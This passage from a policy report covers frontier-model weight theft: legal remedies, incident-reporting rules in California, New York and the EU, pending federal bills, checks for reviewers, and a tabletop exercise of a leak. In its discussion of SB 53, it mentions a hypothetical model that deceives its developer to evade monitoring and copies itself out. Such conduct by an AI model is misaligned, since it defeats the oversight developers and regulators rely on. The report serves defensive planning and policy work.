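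Legal action works best against a thief the lab can name. xAI soon obtained a restraining order against a former engineer, and American trade-secret law lets courts order the seizure of stolen files in extraordinary cases. Legal action is much harder once thousands of strangers have the file, especially if they are abroad. The lab's copyright in the weights is also uncertain, because American law requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Hosting sites still often comply with copyright notices to avoid liability.

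Giving defenders access to the developer's own model is the only one of these remedies that helps even if the thief keeps the copy. But it still depends on whether software maintainers, who already have a long backlog, find time to fix the flaws the model uncovers.

### What the law requires

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty |
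| Weight theft covered | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
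| Faster deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours on the same condition | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

California's SB 53, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. That definition doesn't cover a foreign government's theft of a company's best model if nobody gets hurt. It also doesn't cover weights shared in a public torrent until someone uses them to injure a person and the developer finds out.

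The second kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used stolen weights in a cyberattack that it directed itself, and the attack did $2 billion of damage but hurt nobody, the developer would apparently not have to report it.

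In the other two kinds, a model escapes control and causes death or injury, or deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Such deception is reportable even if it injures no one, so a model that tricked its monitors and copied itself out could be reportable even if a spy's theft of the same weights was not.

The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a theft that is about to cause its first injury.

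Both states' laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so this threshold alone would have excluded its leak.

The New York State Senate's earlier text was broader, counting theft, accidental release or escape of weights as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's injury condition instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, which may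 be the quickest way to cover leaks that don't meet the injury condition.

The EU's code requires developers to report theft of weights, whether by outsiders or by the model itself, even if no one is injured. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the European Commission's position that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make an early report easier to approve.

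Some thefts could still fall outside the code. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which overrides the code's, requires harm to people, property, infrastructure, the environment or fundamental rights. A company could argue that a theft without such harm doesn't qualify, even though the code lists it. It could also point out that the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market, although the code covers a model's whole life. Developers may also comply by means other than the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that do must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*), but they have no fixed number of days in which to do so.

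None of these reports has to be made public. KQED points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no equivalent rule covers AI incidents. California's emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

### Bills that would change this

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, is the most direct attempt to fill the gap. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department. The department would pass the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would set the reporting thresholds, so the bill would cover thefts that injure no one only if officials chose to include them.

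The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set national rules for incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its effect on weight theft would depend on what counts as an incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator that could have dangerous models evaluated and blocked, and none would override stronger state laws. As of 4 December 2026, no such bill had become law.

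A lab can legally commit itself to reporting weight theft without waiting for Congress. California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a lab promises in its framework to report any confirmed weight theft within five days, breaking that promise would violate state law. The lab could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

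### What a reviewer should ask for

A board member, regulator or outside auditor reviewing the plan should first ask who decides how to respond to a leak. The plan should name one person and a deputy, either of whom can shut down a cluster and call the government without waiting for the chief executive. New York will require large developers to name three contacts, but their job is to answer officials' questions, and they may have no authority to stop anything.

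The reviewer should then ask when the last exercise took place and what went wrong. An exercise that found no problems was probably too easy. At least one exercise should start on a weekend, with the usual decision-maker unreachable and no public sign of the theft.

The inventory of copies should be dated and should list every site, version, backup and compressed file, along with who can access each one. The EU's code already calls for a secure register of where developers store unreleased weights. A reviewer can test the inventory by picking a few machines and checking whether their contents match it.

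Finally, the lab should list in advance the events that reopen an earlier release decision. These should include a confirmed theft, a suspected theft that investigators can't rule out within 30 days, and the discovery of a copy not listed in the inventory. Whoever approved the release must then decide whether to approve it again, assuming that outsiders have the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for outside audits, in which each finding states its assumptions and lapses automatically when one fails, and serious incidents trigger a new review.

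They also recommend that auditors examine the whole company, including its protection against model theft, and rely less on the company's own statements. An auditor who sees only the product's test results can't tell whether the lab knows where its weights are. Broader access will matter soon, because the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

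### A tabletop case

In this exercise, the lab from the earlier worked assessment loses Model X, its two-terabyte model with exceptional hacking skills. The lab limits outgoing transfers to ten megabits per second. The exercise starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027.

| Hour | What the lab learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone has been uploading data to an unknown server for 13 days | The duty officer cuts the connection and calls the decision-maker |
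| 3 | About 1.4 terabytes have left | Cancels credentials, saves the logs and stops work on the cluster |
| 12 | The intruder used an engineer's stolen login | Tells the government, and sends other developers the server's address and the method |
| 20 | The inventory shows a compressed 0.5-terabyte copy at the same site, and the logs show that it left first | Declares a full loss |
| 30 | No copy has appeared online | Privately warns makers of operating systems and browsers, and likely targets |
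| 52 | A torrent of the compressed copy appears | Confirms the leak publicly, opens access to all verified defenders and contacts the server's host |
| 60 | The host disconnects the server | Looks for other copies |
| 66 | A second server offers the same file | Sends another request and assumes the file will spread |
| 72 | Several people have the complete file | Reopens the release decision for every product that shares the weights |

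At hour 20, the lab discovered that the thief had a complete, slightly worse version of Model X and had finished copying it out more than eight days before the alarm. At hour 3, the lab could still have believed that the thief had only 70% of the model and couldn't run it. Without a dated inventory, the lab might have learned about the complete version only when the torrent appeared.

The takedown delayed the first complete download by only about six hours. At 100 megabits per second, that download would have finished at hour 63. When the host acted at hour 60, downloaders already had almost three-quarters of the file, and they got the rest from the second server by about hour 69. Private warnings reached the most important software makers 22 hours before the torrent appeared, and the lab could have given them more time by sending the warnings at hour 20.

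At hour 72, nobody has been hurt, so neither California nor New York requires a report. On a cautious reading of the EU's code, the five days began with the first reasonable suspicion on Monday morning, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday. If someone later uses the model in an attack that injures a hospital patient, New York's 72 hours begin once the lab has good reason to believe that the stolen weights were involved. The lab may never get that evidence, because attacks are hard to trace to a particular model.
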